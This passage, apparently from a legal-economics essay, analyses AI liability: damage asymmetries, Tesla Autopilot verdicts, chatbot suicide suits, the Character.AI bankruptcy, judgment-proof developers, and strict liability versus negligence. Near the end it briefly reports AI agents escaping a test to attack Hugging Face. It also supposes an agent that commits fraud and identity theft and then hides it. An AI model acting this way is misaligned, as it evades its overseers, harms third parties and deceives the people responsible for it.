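Courts may also award higher damages for an accident when a machine was driving. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this in two experiments with 967 judges, almost all trial judges, from the United States and Canada. Each judge read about a taxi that hit a pedestrian because glare from a mirrored building confused either a human driver or the sensors of a fully self-driving car. They also read that the two kinds of car had similar accident rates.

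In the first experiment, 531 judges in Minnesota, Texas and Ohio divided the fault between a taxi and a pedestrian who was jaywalking and glancing at her phone. Judges who read about a self-driving taxi assigned it 52% of the fault on average, while those who read about a human-driven taxi assigned it 43%. In those states the pedestrian could recover damages only if the taxi bore at least half the fault, which was the finding of 67% of the judges in the first group and 51% in the second.

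The second experiment gave 436 judges a case in which the taxi company had accepted full liability. The judges only had to decide how much to award for pain and suffering after a concussion with lasting memory problems. About a fifth of them gave no figure. The mean award was $330,000 against the self-driving taxi and $256,000 against the human-driven one, but the median was $100,000 in both groups. Much of the difference came from the extremes. For example, 6% of judges awarded nothing when the taxi drove itself, compared with 13% when a human drove. The overall difference was statistically significant.

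Judges might reasonably expect a machine to avoid accidents that a human could not, which could justify the difference in fault. Different damages for the same injury are harder to justify. Both experiments used hypothetical cases with a taxi company as the defendant, so they don't show how judges would treat a car's manufacturer.

Neither experiment involved a death. If courts raised damages for deaths and injuries by the same proportion, companies would have more reason to prevent accidents, but the deadlier option in the swerving example would still be cheaper. Raising both awards by 29%, the difference between the two means, would widen the gap between the awards from $4.39 million to about $5.66 million.

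The pattern may change when a human and a machine share control of a car. In several experiments that Rachlinski and Wistrich review, people blamed the human driver more than the machine.

### One jury, one death and one serious injury

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury had to divide the blame for a fatal crash between a driver and Tesla. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe then struck two people standing next to it, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

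Autopilot did not choose between victims in this crash. The plaintiffs' lawyer, quoted by DW, objected that Tesla had designed the system for controlled-access highways but let drivers use it elsewhere. Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, and 33% to Tesla. The law firm Hanson Bridgett reports the full compensatory awards, and the CarComplaints article *Benavides v. Tesla* gives Tesla's share of each.

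| | Death of Benavides Leon | Injury of Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | $59 million | $70 million | $129 million |
| Tesla's 33% share | $19.47 million | $23.1 million | $42.57 million |

The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, for the two plaintiffs to split, which brought Tesla's total to $242.57 million.

The death therefore cost Tesla about 16% less in compensatory damages than the injury. This comparison is cleaner than most because the same jury heard the same evidence and applied the same share of fault to both, but it is still a single case. The gap is also much smaller than in the invented example. With the jury's figures, swerving would cost a company $23.95 million and braking in lane $24.7 million, so swerving, the safer choice, would also be cheaper.

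The award for the death was high because Florida does not limit damages to pecuniary loss and lets parents claim for their own pain and suffering when a child under 25 dies. The $59 million was for her parents' suffering and included nothing for the life she lost. If she had left no close family, the award could have been a tiny fraction of that.

The case also shows how hard it is to predict what a lawsuit will cost. Tesla refused to settle for $60 million, as Fortune (2025) reported, and the jury then awarded about four times as much. If a company can misjudge an award that badly just before a trial, its engineers could hardly have designed a car years earlier around a 16% difference between awards. Large and regular differences, such as the cost of lifelong care, are easier to plan around.

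Records helped the plaintiffs, who struggled to obtain them. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the judge penalised Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations. Tesla had denied having certain data from the crash, but an outside researcher retrieved them.

The final cost to Tesla is still uncertain. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief on Tesla's side in July, lists the appeal as pending. The Washington Legal Foundation argues that Tesla should pay no punitive damages or, failing that, no more than $42.57 million under the Constitution. It puts the limit under Florida's cap at $127.71 million, three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. The plaintiffs want to apply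 the cap to the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which would put the limit at $387 million and leave the punitive award intact. Tesla (2025) had also asked the trial court to reduce the total compensatory damages to no more than $69 million.

A company cannot assume that every death will lead to punitive damages. In February 2025, a Florida appeals court barred them in a suit over another fatal Tesla crash from 2019. The widow who sued had not shown that Tesla probably knew its system would cause death or serious injury, according to *Tesla Wins Punitive Damages Appeal In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* (Capriel, 2025). A company that averaged the two cases would expect much less than $200 million per crash, though perhaps still enough to outweigh a modest difference between awards.

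### Deaths linked to chatbots

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege in *Raine v. OpenAI* that ChatGPT encouraged him and helped him plan his death. California compensates parents for lost companionship but not for grief, and the financial loss from a teenager's death is usually small. A teenager who survived a suicide attempt with severe brain damage could claim for decades of care, so compensatory damages might well be higher than for a death.

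A chatbot's developer would find it hard to exploit this difference. In the swerving example, the company could accept more deaths in exchange for fewer disabling injuries. Chatbot developers rarely have that option, because measures that prevent suicides, such as directing users to a crisis line, should also prevent attempts that people survive. The low award for a death then gives the developer too little reason to take care, but no reason to prefer a death to an injury.

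Deaths can also cost a developer more than the milder harms chatbots cause. A user who becomes distressed or delusional but isn't physically injured often has a weak claim, because American courts restrict damages for purely emotional harm.

The difference between awards could still affect which problems a developer fixes first. Suppose its engineers have time for only one of two fixes. The first would prevent five suicides a year among users without dependants, and the second would prevent one disabling overdose a year caused by bad medical advice. If the developer had to pay the awards used earlier in every case, the first fix would save it $50,000 a year and the second $5.45 million. It would have a financial reason to start with the suicides only if each one cost it about $1.1 million more in punitive damages, fines or lost customers.

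## When the harm is larger than the company can pay

The awards in the previous examples came to a few million dollars each, which a large company can pay. Some AI failures could do far more damage than the developer could pay for. Lawyers call a company in that position judgment-proof.

### Shavell's model

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm. They lose $30,000, the same as if they had caused only $30,000 of harm. In the notation used earlier, a company with assets A that causes harm h pays whichever is smaller, written min(h, A). Under strict liability it therefore minimises

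x + p(x)·min(h, A).

When the harm h is larger than the company's assets A, the company takes too little care. Shavell proves that a company with very few assets takes no care at all, and that above a certain level of assets, its care rises with them. The company may also start activities that do more harm than good. In Shavell's example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the company itself can lose at most $100 million.

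Ramakrishnan gives figures for an AI developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The chance of this is 2% if the developer does nothing, and any of three safety regimes would reduce it. The table treats each cost as the full price of the regime and adds it to either the expected harm to society or the developer's expected liability under strict liability.

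| Safety regime | Cost | Risk | Expected harm | Cost plus expected harm | Cost plus expected liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $400 million | $205 million |

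The comprehensive regime is best for society, but the developer chooses the basic one. This choice saves the developer $145 million and adds $1.8 billion to the expected harm.

The harm is 40 times the developer's assets, so $40 of expected harm costs the developer only $1. The developer will pay for a precaution only if each dollar prevents at least $40 of harm. The basic regime prevents $200 of harm per dollar. Moving up to the advanced regime prevents $25 per extra dollar, and moving from there to the comprehensive regime prevents about $5. Both steps prevent much more harm than they cost, but the developer would lose money on them.

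With the same figures, a developer worth less than $1 billion would buy no safety at all. One worth between $1 billion and $8 billion would choose the basic regime, one worth up to $37.5 billion the advanced regime, and one worth more than that the comprehensive regime. A developer can therefore make the best choice without being able to pay the whole $200 billion, but only because it has just four options. If it could buy safety in small steps, it would buy too little whenever its assets were below $200 billion.

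The developer may also release a model that it should have withheld. Suppose the model's benefits are worth $300 million, all of which the developer earns. Even with the comprehensive regime, releasing the model costs society $400 million. With the basic regime, the developer expects to pay only $60 million, so it releases the model for an expected profit of $240 million.

Ramakrishnan uses his figures to argue for a negligence rule, under which a careful developer might owe nothing. However, *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) finds that strict liability can produce more care when care costs money.

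### Gambling for resurrection

A company that already expects to fail may have nothing left to lose, while a solvent company still has its assets at stake. Economists call it "gambling for resurrection" when a failing company takes a risk that is bad on average but gives its owners their only chance of keeping something.

Suppose a developer has $5 billion in assets and owes $6 billion to people injured by an earlier model. If it closes, the injured people share the $5 billion and the owners get nothing. It could instead rush out a new model, with a 10% chance of earning $3 billion and a 90% chance of causing another $2 billion of harm. Counting that harm, the release loses $1.5 billion on average. But if it succeeds, the developer can pay its debts and leave its owners $2 billion. If it fails, the owners get nothing, as they would if the company closed. The gamble is therefore worth an average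 of $200 million to them. Much of the loss falls on the people injured earlier, whose expected compensation drops from $5 billion to about $4 billion.

The incentive to take care weakens well before a company becomes insolvent. Many AI startups lose money and may fail for reasons unrelated to safety. Suppose the $5 billion developer in the table had a 90% chance of going bankrupt for other reasons before it had to pay any damages. A catastrophe would then cost it only $500 million on average, and it would spend nothing on safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists financial distress among the pressures that can distort a company's choices. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, also describes an "existential race to capture market share" among frontier AI developers.

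Studies of real companies disagree about how often owners gamble in this way. Eisdorfer (2008), in *Empirical Evidence of Risk Shifting in Financially Distressed Firms*, found signs of it in 40 years of data. Distressed companies invested more when uncertainty rose, whereas healthy companies usually invest less. Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, found that companies took less investment risk as they approached distress, especially if they had bank loans or short-term debt. Lenders can refuse to renew a loan if a weak borrower takes large risks. But both studies measured financial risk, and a lender may care less about danger to strangers, particularly if its loan is secured.

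### How the company's structure changes what it can lose

Limited liability means shareholders can lose only what they invested. A large company can get the same protection by putting a risky product in a subsidiary, a separate company that it owns. Courts usually treat the subsidiary's debts as the subsidiary's alone, though they can hold the parent liable for its own negligence or, in rare cases, for abusing the corporate form. In the example above, a parent with $50 billion would choose the comprehensive regime if it released the model itself, while a subsidiary with $500 million would choose no safety regime.

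Owners can also take money out of a company before anyone sues. For example, the company might borrow against its assets and pay the cash to its shareholders. If it later fails, the lender has first claim on those assets and the injured people get less.

Bankruptcy law sets the order in which people are paid from what remains. Secured lenders generally come first, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy and certain priority debts, such as some wages and taxes. Injured people usually rank alongside suppliers and other unsecured creditors, and shareholders come last. This order matters greatly to injured people but less for deterrence, because the owners of an insolvent company lose their investment whoever receives the money.

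Trout adds that a company may take less care if it expects a government bailout. The effect depends on whom the government rescues. The owners still lose everything if it compensates the victims and lets the company fail, but they may keep their shares if it pays the claims to keep an important developer running. A developer worth $10 billion that saw a 50% chance of this kind of rescue would act as if it had only $5 billion to lose, and would choose the basic regime instead of the advanced one.

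### Evidence from hazardous industries

Most of the evidence on how companies respond comes from pollution and industrial hazards. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, compared American industries with different levels of hazard. They estimated that companies' attempts to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. Small companies may also have multiplied in hazardous industries for other reasons, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a study of a change in the law would be.

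In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) studied a US Supreme Court decision that strengthened some parent companies' protection from the cost of cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. The affected subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% relative to other subsidiaries. This seems to have happened because they invested less in pollution control, not because they produced more.

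In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) examined a Texas insurance requirement that made it harder for oil and gas producers to escape liability through bankruptcy. Small producers cut their output and did less environmental damage. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

These two studies are good evidence that limits on what a company can lose affect how carefully it operates. The 5% to 9% rise in emissions is much smaller than the effect in Shavell's model, where a company with few assets takes no care. One likely reason is that environmental regulators still required some precautions. The studies also cover fairly common kinds of damage, so they can't show how a developer would treat a remote chance of catastrophe.

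### What AI developers could pay

The largest AI developers have far more to lose than the company in Ramakrishnan's example. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold shares at a $500 billion valuation. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about $98 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of September 2025. In September, a judge also gave preliminary approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books. The judgment-proof problem can begin for a small company with a single verdict like the $243 million one against Tesla, but for companies of this size it begins with disasters costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

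Victims may be unable to collect a company's full market value, because that value depends on the profits investors expect, which a disaster could wipe out. The owners would still lose that value, so the prospect of losing it can deter them even though no claimant would receive it. An AI company may also own less than it appears to. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that an AI company's products may combine its own code and data with parts that it licenses from others.

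Insurance covers only a small part of the gap. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.15% of the losses from a $200 billion catastrophe.

Insurers have been reluctant to offer more, and companies may not want to buy it. If the person with $30,000 buys insurance for $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium pays for harm that they couldn't have paid for anyway. In Shavell's model, a judgment-proof company that cares only about its average profit therefore buys no insurance. A company that dislikes risk buys it only if it has enough assets to protect. If the insurer can see how careful the company is and set the premium accordingly, full insurance leads to the right level of care. If it can't, insurance may make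 the company less careful. This complicates the case for compulsory insurance, which *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) considers.

### The Character.AI bankruptcy

The lawsuits against Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots that play characters, show what can happen when injured people sue a company with little money. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. Other families also sued. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several of these cases on undisclosed terms (Fortune, 2026).

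The settlements did not end the claims. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) sued the company and its two founders in January, and the law firm Gibbs Mura (2026) announced another suit over harm to young users in August.

On October 12, 2026, the company behind Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a business keep running while a court supervises its restructuring or sale. It owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", as quoted in CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

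Character.AI might well have failed without the lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's court declaration. The company spent about $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

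The company had once been worth much more. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Google paid about $2.7 billion in 2024 in a deal that licensed its technology and brought its founders back to Google. Much of that money went to shareholders. Whatever the reason for the deal, it is hard for later claimants to recover money that shareholders have already received.

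The company held an auction in December. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed in November, won the platform with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims the company holds.

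If Disney's payment is all cash, the two sales would raise about $45 million, less than the company's reported debt and less than the $56.1 million it spent on computing in the first eight months of 2026. The sales still need the court's approval, and the hearing is scheduled for December 7 and 8. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general moved in November to block the sale because of concerns about children's data.

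Injured users probably won't be able to sue the new owner over harm from before the sale. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company says it wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. According to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026), the contract for Smirks and Pangs's opening bid of $10 million required a court finding that the buyer had no liability for users' interactions with Character.AI before the sale. If the final order includes that finding, injured users can claim only against what is left of the old company, any insurance it has and other defendants.

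They would have to share the company's money with everyone else it owes. Suppose that legal costs and higher-ranking creditors take $15 million of the $45 million, leaving $30 million for $60 million of unsecured debts. Each unsecured creditor then receives 50 cents on the dollar. If a court also awarded one family $100 million, the unsecured debts would rise to $160 million and each creditor would receive about 19 cents on the dollar. The company would pay out the same $45 million either way.

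How much injured users will recover is unknown. Bot Mutiny reports that the early court filings it reviewed do not address how the lawsuits will be treated. The users' best chance of full payment may be a claim against a richer defendant. In May 2025 the judge in Garcia's case let claims proceed against Google and the two founders, according to the law firm Wisner Baum. That ruling did not decide whether any of them was liable, and later claimants would have to prove their own cases.

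There is little sign that Character.AI gambled with users' safety as its money ran out. In November 2025 it restricted open-ended chats for users under 18, although Kentucky objected that the restriction applied only to users who reported being under 18. The company's finances may still have limited its safety spending, but the public record doesn't show whether they did.

### Harm that leaves nobody to sue

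A company pays damages only if someone can claim them. In the earlier example of the woman with a husband and child, her death cost the defendant $1.06 million. If the same accident also killed her husband and child, and no other relative could claim, the defendant might owe only $30,000 for three funerals. Because of this damage asymmetry, the defendant would owe far less for three deaths than for one.

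Human extinction is the extreme case. A developer that caused a trillion-dollar disaster could lose everything it owned to the survivors' claims. After extinction, the developer would pay nothing because there would be no claimants and no courts.

Extinction would also kill the people who run the company, which gives them a strong personal reason to avoid it. But their lives are a tiny part of what is at stake. If a statistical life is valued at $6 million, a 0.1% risk of death costs $6,000 for one person and $48 trillion for the world's 8 billion people, not counting anyone who would have been born later. An executive who considered only their own life and money would accept that risk for any gain above $6,000. Damages after extinction cannot correct this, so a financial penalty could deter the company only if it had to pay beforehand.

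## Strict liability and negligence compared

Two American law professors disagree about whether strict liability or negligence should govern advanced AI. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability. Developers would bear the risks they create for other people, and courts wouldn't have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a technical field. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, although he wants courts to make it easier for victims to prove.

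### When a disaster would bankrupt the developer

Ramakrishnan argues for negligence partly from the earlier example, in which a developer chooses between an option with a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage and a more profitable option with a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, a developer worth $800 billion expects to lose $8 billion either way (1% × $800 billion).

If courts applying a negligence rule always found the riskier release negligent and never the safer one, the developer's expected liability would be $8 billion for the riskier release and zero for the safer one. The developer would choose the safer release unless the riskier one earned at least $8 billion more.

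Real courts are less predictable. Write *a* for the chance of escaping liability after the safer release and *b* for the chance after the riskier one. With a probability p of disaster and assets A, the safer release lowers the developer's expected liability by

p · A · (a − b).

| Chance of escaping liability, safer release | Chance of escaping liability, riskier release | Reward for choosing the safer release |
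|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $8 billion |
| 30% | 10% | $1.6 billion |
| 10% | 5% | $400 million |
| 5% | 5% | $0 |

Ramakrishnan argues that with so much at stake, even a modest increase in the odds of escaping liability gives the developer a significant incentive. The table supports this, but the riskier release adds $40 billion of expected harm, so even perfectly accurate courts would give the developer only a fifth of the incentive it should have.

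The argument also requires that juries sometimes find a developer not liable after a catastrophe. Jurors who have just lived through a trillion-dollar disaster may assume that the developer was careless. If they find every developer liable, *a* and *b* are both zero and negligence works like strict liability. The same happens if courts can't tell real care from impressive paperwork, because the two releases then have the same chance of escaping liability. There are no verdicts on disasters of this size to show what juries would do.

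Courts can also defeat the purpose of negligence liability by requiring too much care. In the earlier example of the $5 billion developer and the three safety regimes, if courts required the comprehensive regime, complying would cost $200 million. Buying only the basic regime and risking bankruptcy would cost $60 million, so the developer would choose that, as it would under strict liability. If courts required only the advanced regime, complying would cost $50 million and the developer would comply. The less demanding standard would halve the risk of catastrophe, from 1% to 0.5%.

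The next table shows how much a developer must be worth before each regime becomes its cheapest choice.

| Safety regime | Under strict liability | Under negligence, if courts require this regime |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | $1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Advanced | $8 billion | $4 billion |
| Comprehensive | $37.5 billion | $30 billion |

Some developers would therefore take more care under negligence than under strict liability, provided courts judge care accurately. This advantage is large for the advanced regime and small for the comprehensive one.

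Ramakrishnan adds that negligence gives a company's lawyers a stronger argument for safety, because they can tell managers that following the best safety practices offers some protection from ruin, which isn't true under strict liability. But the policy writer Dean Ball argues in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that managers tend to put extreme risks aside instead of planning for them. If so, neither rule would have much effect on catastrophic risks.

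Weil doesn't expect ordinary damages to deter disasters that nobody could pay for. He would add punitive damages for near misses and compulsory insurance, so the insolvency argument is a stronger objection to strict liability alone than to his whole proposal.

### The decision to build or release

Economists distinguish how carefully someone does something from how much of it they do, which they call the activity level. A driver can drive carefully and still endanger people by making needless trips. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, points out that when an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts look at whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding. They don't consider whether the trip was worth the risk, or whether a lighter car would have been enough. He expects courts to treat AI the same way, checking whether a company used well-established safety techniques but not whether it should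 have built the system at all.

Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $50 million and bring no other benefit. Even if the developer takes every established precaution, the release has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, which the developer could afford to pay for. The expected harm is $100 million, so the model should not be released. Strict liability would make the release unprofitable. Under a negligence rule that penalizes only a failure to take precautions, the developer would owe nothing and would release the model.

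Now suppose the developer could invent a new safety technique for $20 million that halves the risk. The invention would save it $50 million in expected damages under strict liability but nothing under negligence, because courts don't expect companies to use techniques that don't exist yet. This difference matters for AI because, Weil thinks, nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. He notes that Ramakrishnan and his co-authors accepted in 2024 that only strict liability rewards this kind of research.

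Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a drug company breaches its duty if it knowingly sells a drug "too harmful to be used by anyone". In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), the British judge Lord Reid said that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Ramakrishnan thinks that courts excuse needless car trips because society accepts them, and that society does not accept the release of dangerous AI in the same way. The related article *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that courts should not excuse a developer just because an AI agent caused harm in a novel or obscure way.

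These precedents show that a court can condemn the decision to sell something, but they don't show that courts often do. A model that helps millions of people is not "too harmful to be used by anyone". The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, also says that courts may reject claims that making a product is negligent in itself.

Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers may well expect juries to reject that argument. In *Raine*, for example, OpenAI answered instead that it had tested the model thoroughly and built in safeguards. But this answer also fits Weil's prediction, because it is about precautions and not about whether to release the model.

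Ramakrishnan's two arguments are also in tension. He expects juries to be harsh on a developer that released a model it could not make safe. The harsher they are, the less a careful developer can expect to escape liability after a catastrophe, and the weaker its incentive to take care near bankruptcy. He could answer that juries would still excuse a release whose benefits clearly justified the risk, but they would have to make that judgment after the disaster.

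A current lawsuit challenges a decision to run a dangerous activity. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The suit relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so it will not settle what negligence covers.

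### Benefits that the developer doesn't earn

Strict liability can also deter too much. A developer earns only part of the value its model creates, but under strict liability it pays for all the harm. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. He thinks almost every court would refuse to hold the developer liable just because the model's teaching made the theft possible. General-purpose models have so many uses that their developers would struggle to foresee, or insure against, every way people might misuse them.

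Suppose a model can find security flaws in software. Companies that use it to protect themselves gain $10 million a year, of which the developer earns $1 million. Criminals use it to cause $3 million of harm. The capability is worth $7 million to society, but under strict liability the developer loses $2 million by offering it. The developer would probably train the model to refuse such requests. Under negligence, a court could find that offering the capability was reasonable, and the developer would then keep its $1 million.

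Shavell, whom Ramakrishnan quotes, answers that the government should combine strict liability with subsidies for the outside benefits. In this example, the government could pay the developer $9 million a year to offer the capability. The developer would then gain $7 million after paying for the harm, which equals the gain to society.

Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could run such a scheme. A general grant for AI research wouldn't work, because the developer could take the grant and still save $2 million by withholding the capability. The subsidy would have to reward particular capabilities in particular circumstances, and officials would need to know what each one is worth. He sees no prospect of one soon, and thinks courts should choose a liability rule on that assumption.

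Weil thinks that letting developers make others bear their risks is itself a badly targeted subsidy. In the example, the developer saves $3 million under a negligence rule, which is the size of the harm, although it doesn't capture $9 million of the benefit. If the capability became more dangerous but courts still considered it reasonable, the developer would save more.

Courts also need much of the same information as the subsidy officials, since they have to weigh a capability's benefits against its risks. They can do this one case at a time and with evidence from both sides, but they will make mistakes. Ramakrishnan accepts that mistakes and legal costs could make developers too cautious under negligence as well, and suggests that judges dismiss many misuse claims early.

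### Strict liability for abnormal dangers

A narrower proposal would limit strict liability to the most dangerous kinds of AI. American law already applies it to abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and create large risks even when people do them carefully. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, cites blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples, and would treat the development of frontier AI similarly. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, thinks the attack on Hugging Face supports this, because safeguards cannot remove the risk that advanced models pose to computer systems. He acknowledges that courts have traditionally used the doctrine for physical injury and property damage, not for stolen data or financial loss.

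Ramakrishnan sees other legal obstacles to applying strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to AI. Courts have generally applied the doctrine to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. Selling guns, for example, is not covered. The Restatement also excludes activities in common use, so the doctrine will fit AI less well as more companies build powerful models.

Legislatures could remove these obstacles, but they would still have to decide which capabilities are abnormally dangerous. A model that can attack a power grid on its own seems to qualify. Models that find flaws in complex code, or only in simple code, are less clear cases. Ramakrishnan argues that these capabilities differ only in how much risk they create, and courts already consider the degree of risk under negligence. Releasing a model that can find flaws may also help defenders more than attackers.

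Another approach is to choose between strict liability and negligence based on the type of harm. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, proposes no-fault liability for physical injuries from AI systems such as self-driving cars and medical AI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, which include 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage within a year.

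Such a threshold is easier to apply than a list of capabilities, and it creates a sharp jump in liability. A careful developer might owe nothing for 99 deaths and full damages for 100, which would give it a strong reason to keep failures small. But once the damages exceeded the developer's assets, it would again have no financial reason to prefer a smaller disaster.

### Inferring carelessness from a malfunction

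Strict liability also spares victims the need to prove carelessness. The Future of Life Institute (2026) calls this an impossible burden, because a few companies keep the evidence about design, training and safety inside their labs.

Ramakrishnan proposes a middle way, which he calls a malfunction doctrine. If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, such as by encouraging a user to kill himself, the jury could infer that the developer was careless without any other evidence. Courts already allow this inference in some accidents, calling it *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had taken reasonable care.

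The doctrine would not cover every harmful answer. A jury could infer carelessness if a medical chatbot made up an obviously false fact and a patient died, but the family would need other evidence of carelessness if the chatbot had suggested a plausible diagnosis that turned out to be wrong. Developers could therefore offer useful but imperfect medical advice without paying for every error. The doctrine also would not help victims when a model does what a criminal asks, because following the request may not be a malfunction.

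Under negligence, a careful developer could still escape liability, so some of the incentive to take care would survive near bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan describes the chance of escape as meaningful but small. If that chance were 10% for the safer of the two trillion-dollar releases and 2% for the riskier one, choosing the safer release would reduce expected liability by $640 million under negligence and by nothing under strict liability.

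Victims would still have to prove causation. If a developer skipped a safety test, for example, the victim would have to show that the test would have prevented the injury. Weil considers this a serious obstacle because AI models are opaque. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it raises the risk of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a court may infer that the act caused it.

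Negligence law also rarely covers purely financial or emotional harm. If a carelessly designed AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no claim. Ramakrishnan would extend the developer's duty of care to behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it.

With that change, Ramakrishnan's proposal comes close to Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped to design. In Weil's example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends fraudulent emails, steals people's identities and hides what it has done. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the agent's conduct would be a tort for a human, and if neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. Ramakrishnan would also start from conduct that would be wrongful for a human. The main remaining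 difference in cases like this one is that he would excuse a developer that had taken reasonable care.

### Doubts within the AI safety community

Some people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI also oppose strict liability. They argue that the comparison with dynamite is weak, because everyone agrees that explosives are dangerous and has seen the damage they do, while experts still disagree about those risks from AI. The attack on Hugging Face weakens this objection a little, because it showed that AI agents can escape a test and break into another company's systems, but it was far from a catastrophe.

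They also doubt that strict liability would end arguments about fault. American product liability is often called strict, yet victims usually have to prove that the product was defective, which can require much the same evidence as proving negligence. These critics would rather turn good safety practices into demanding legal duties and make developers prove that they met them. Their proposal resembles the stronger version of Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine. Such duties would make developers adopt the required practices, but would give them less reason to look for better ones than strict liability would.

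The last objection to strict liability is political. Governments want their countries to lead in AI and may reject a rule that seems to threaten this, so campaigners could achieve more by pushing for a more modest law. The European Commission's draft AI liability directive, which it later abandoned, kept liability based on fault. Political resistance is a reason to campaign for a different rule, but it doesn't show that strict liability would work badly.

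### Which rule does worse

| Distortion | Rule that does worse | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference to the size of a disaster the developer can't pay for | Strict liability | Care cannot reduce what the developer owes; negligence helps only if courts recognise care |
| Risky releases and too little research into new precautions | Negligence | Courts mostly judge established precautions |
| Withholding useful capabilities | Strict liability | The developer pays for all the harm but earns only part of the benefit |
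| Victims unable to prove carelessness | Negligence | The developer holds the evidence; the malfunction doctrine helps in clear cases |
| Damages for a death lower than for an injury | Strict liability | Under negligence, a company can avoid both payments by taking proper care |
| Avoiding tests that leave records | Neither clearly | Test results can help victims prove their case under both rules |

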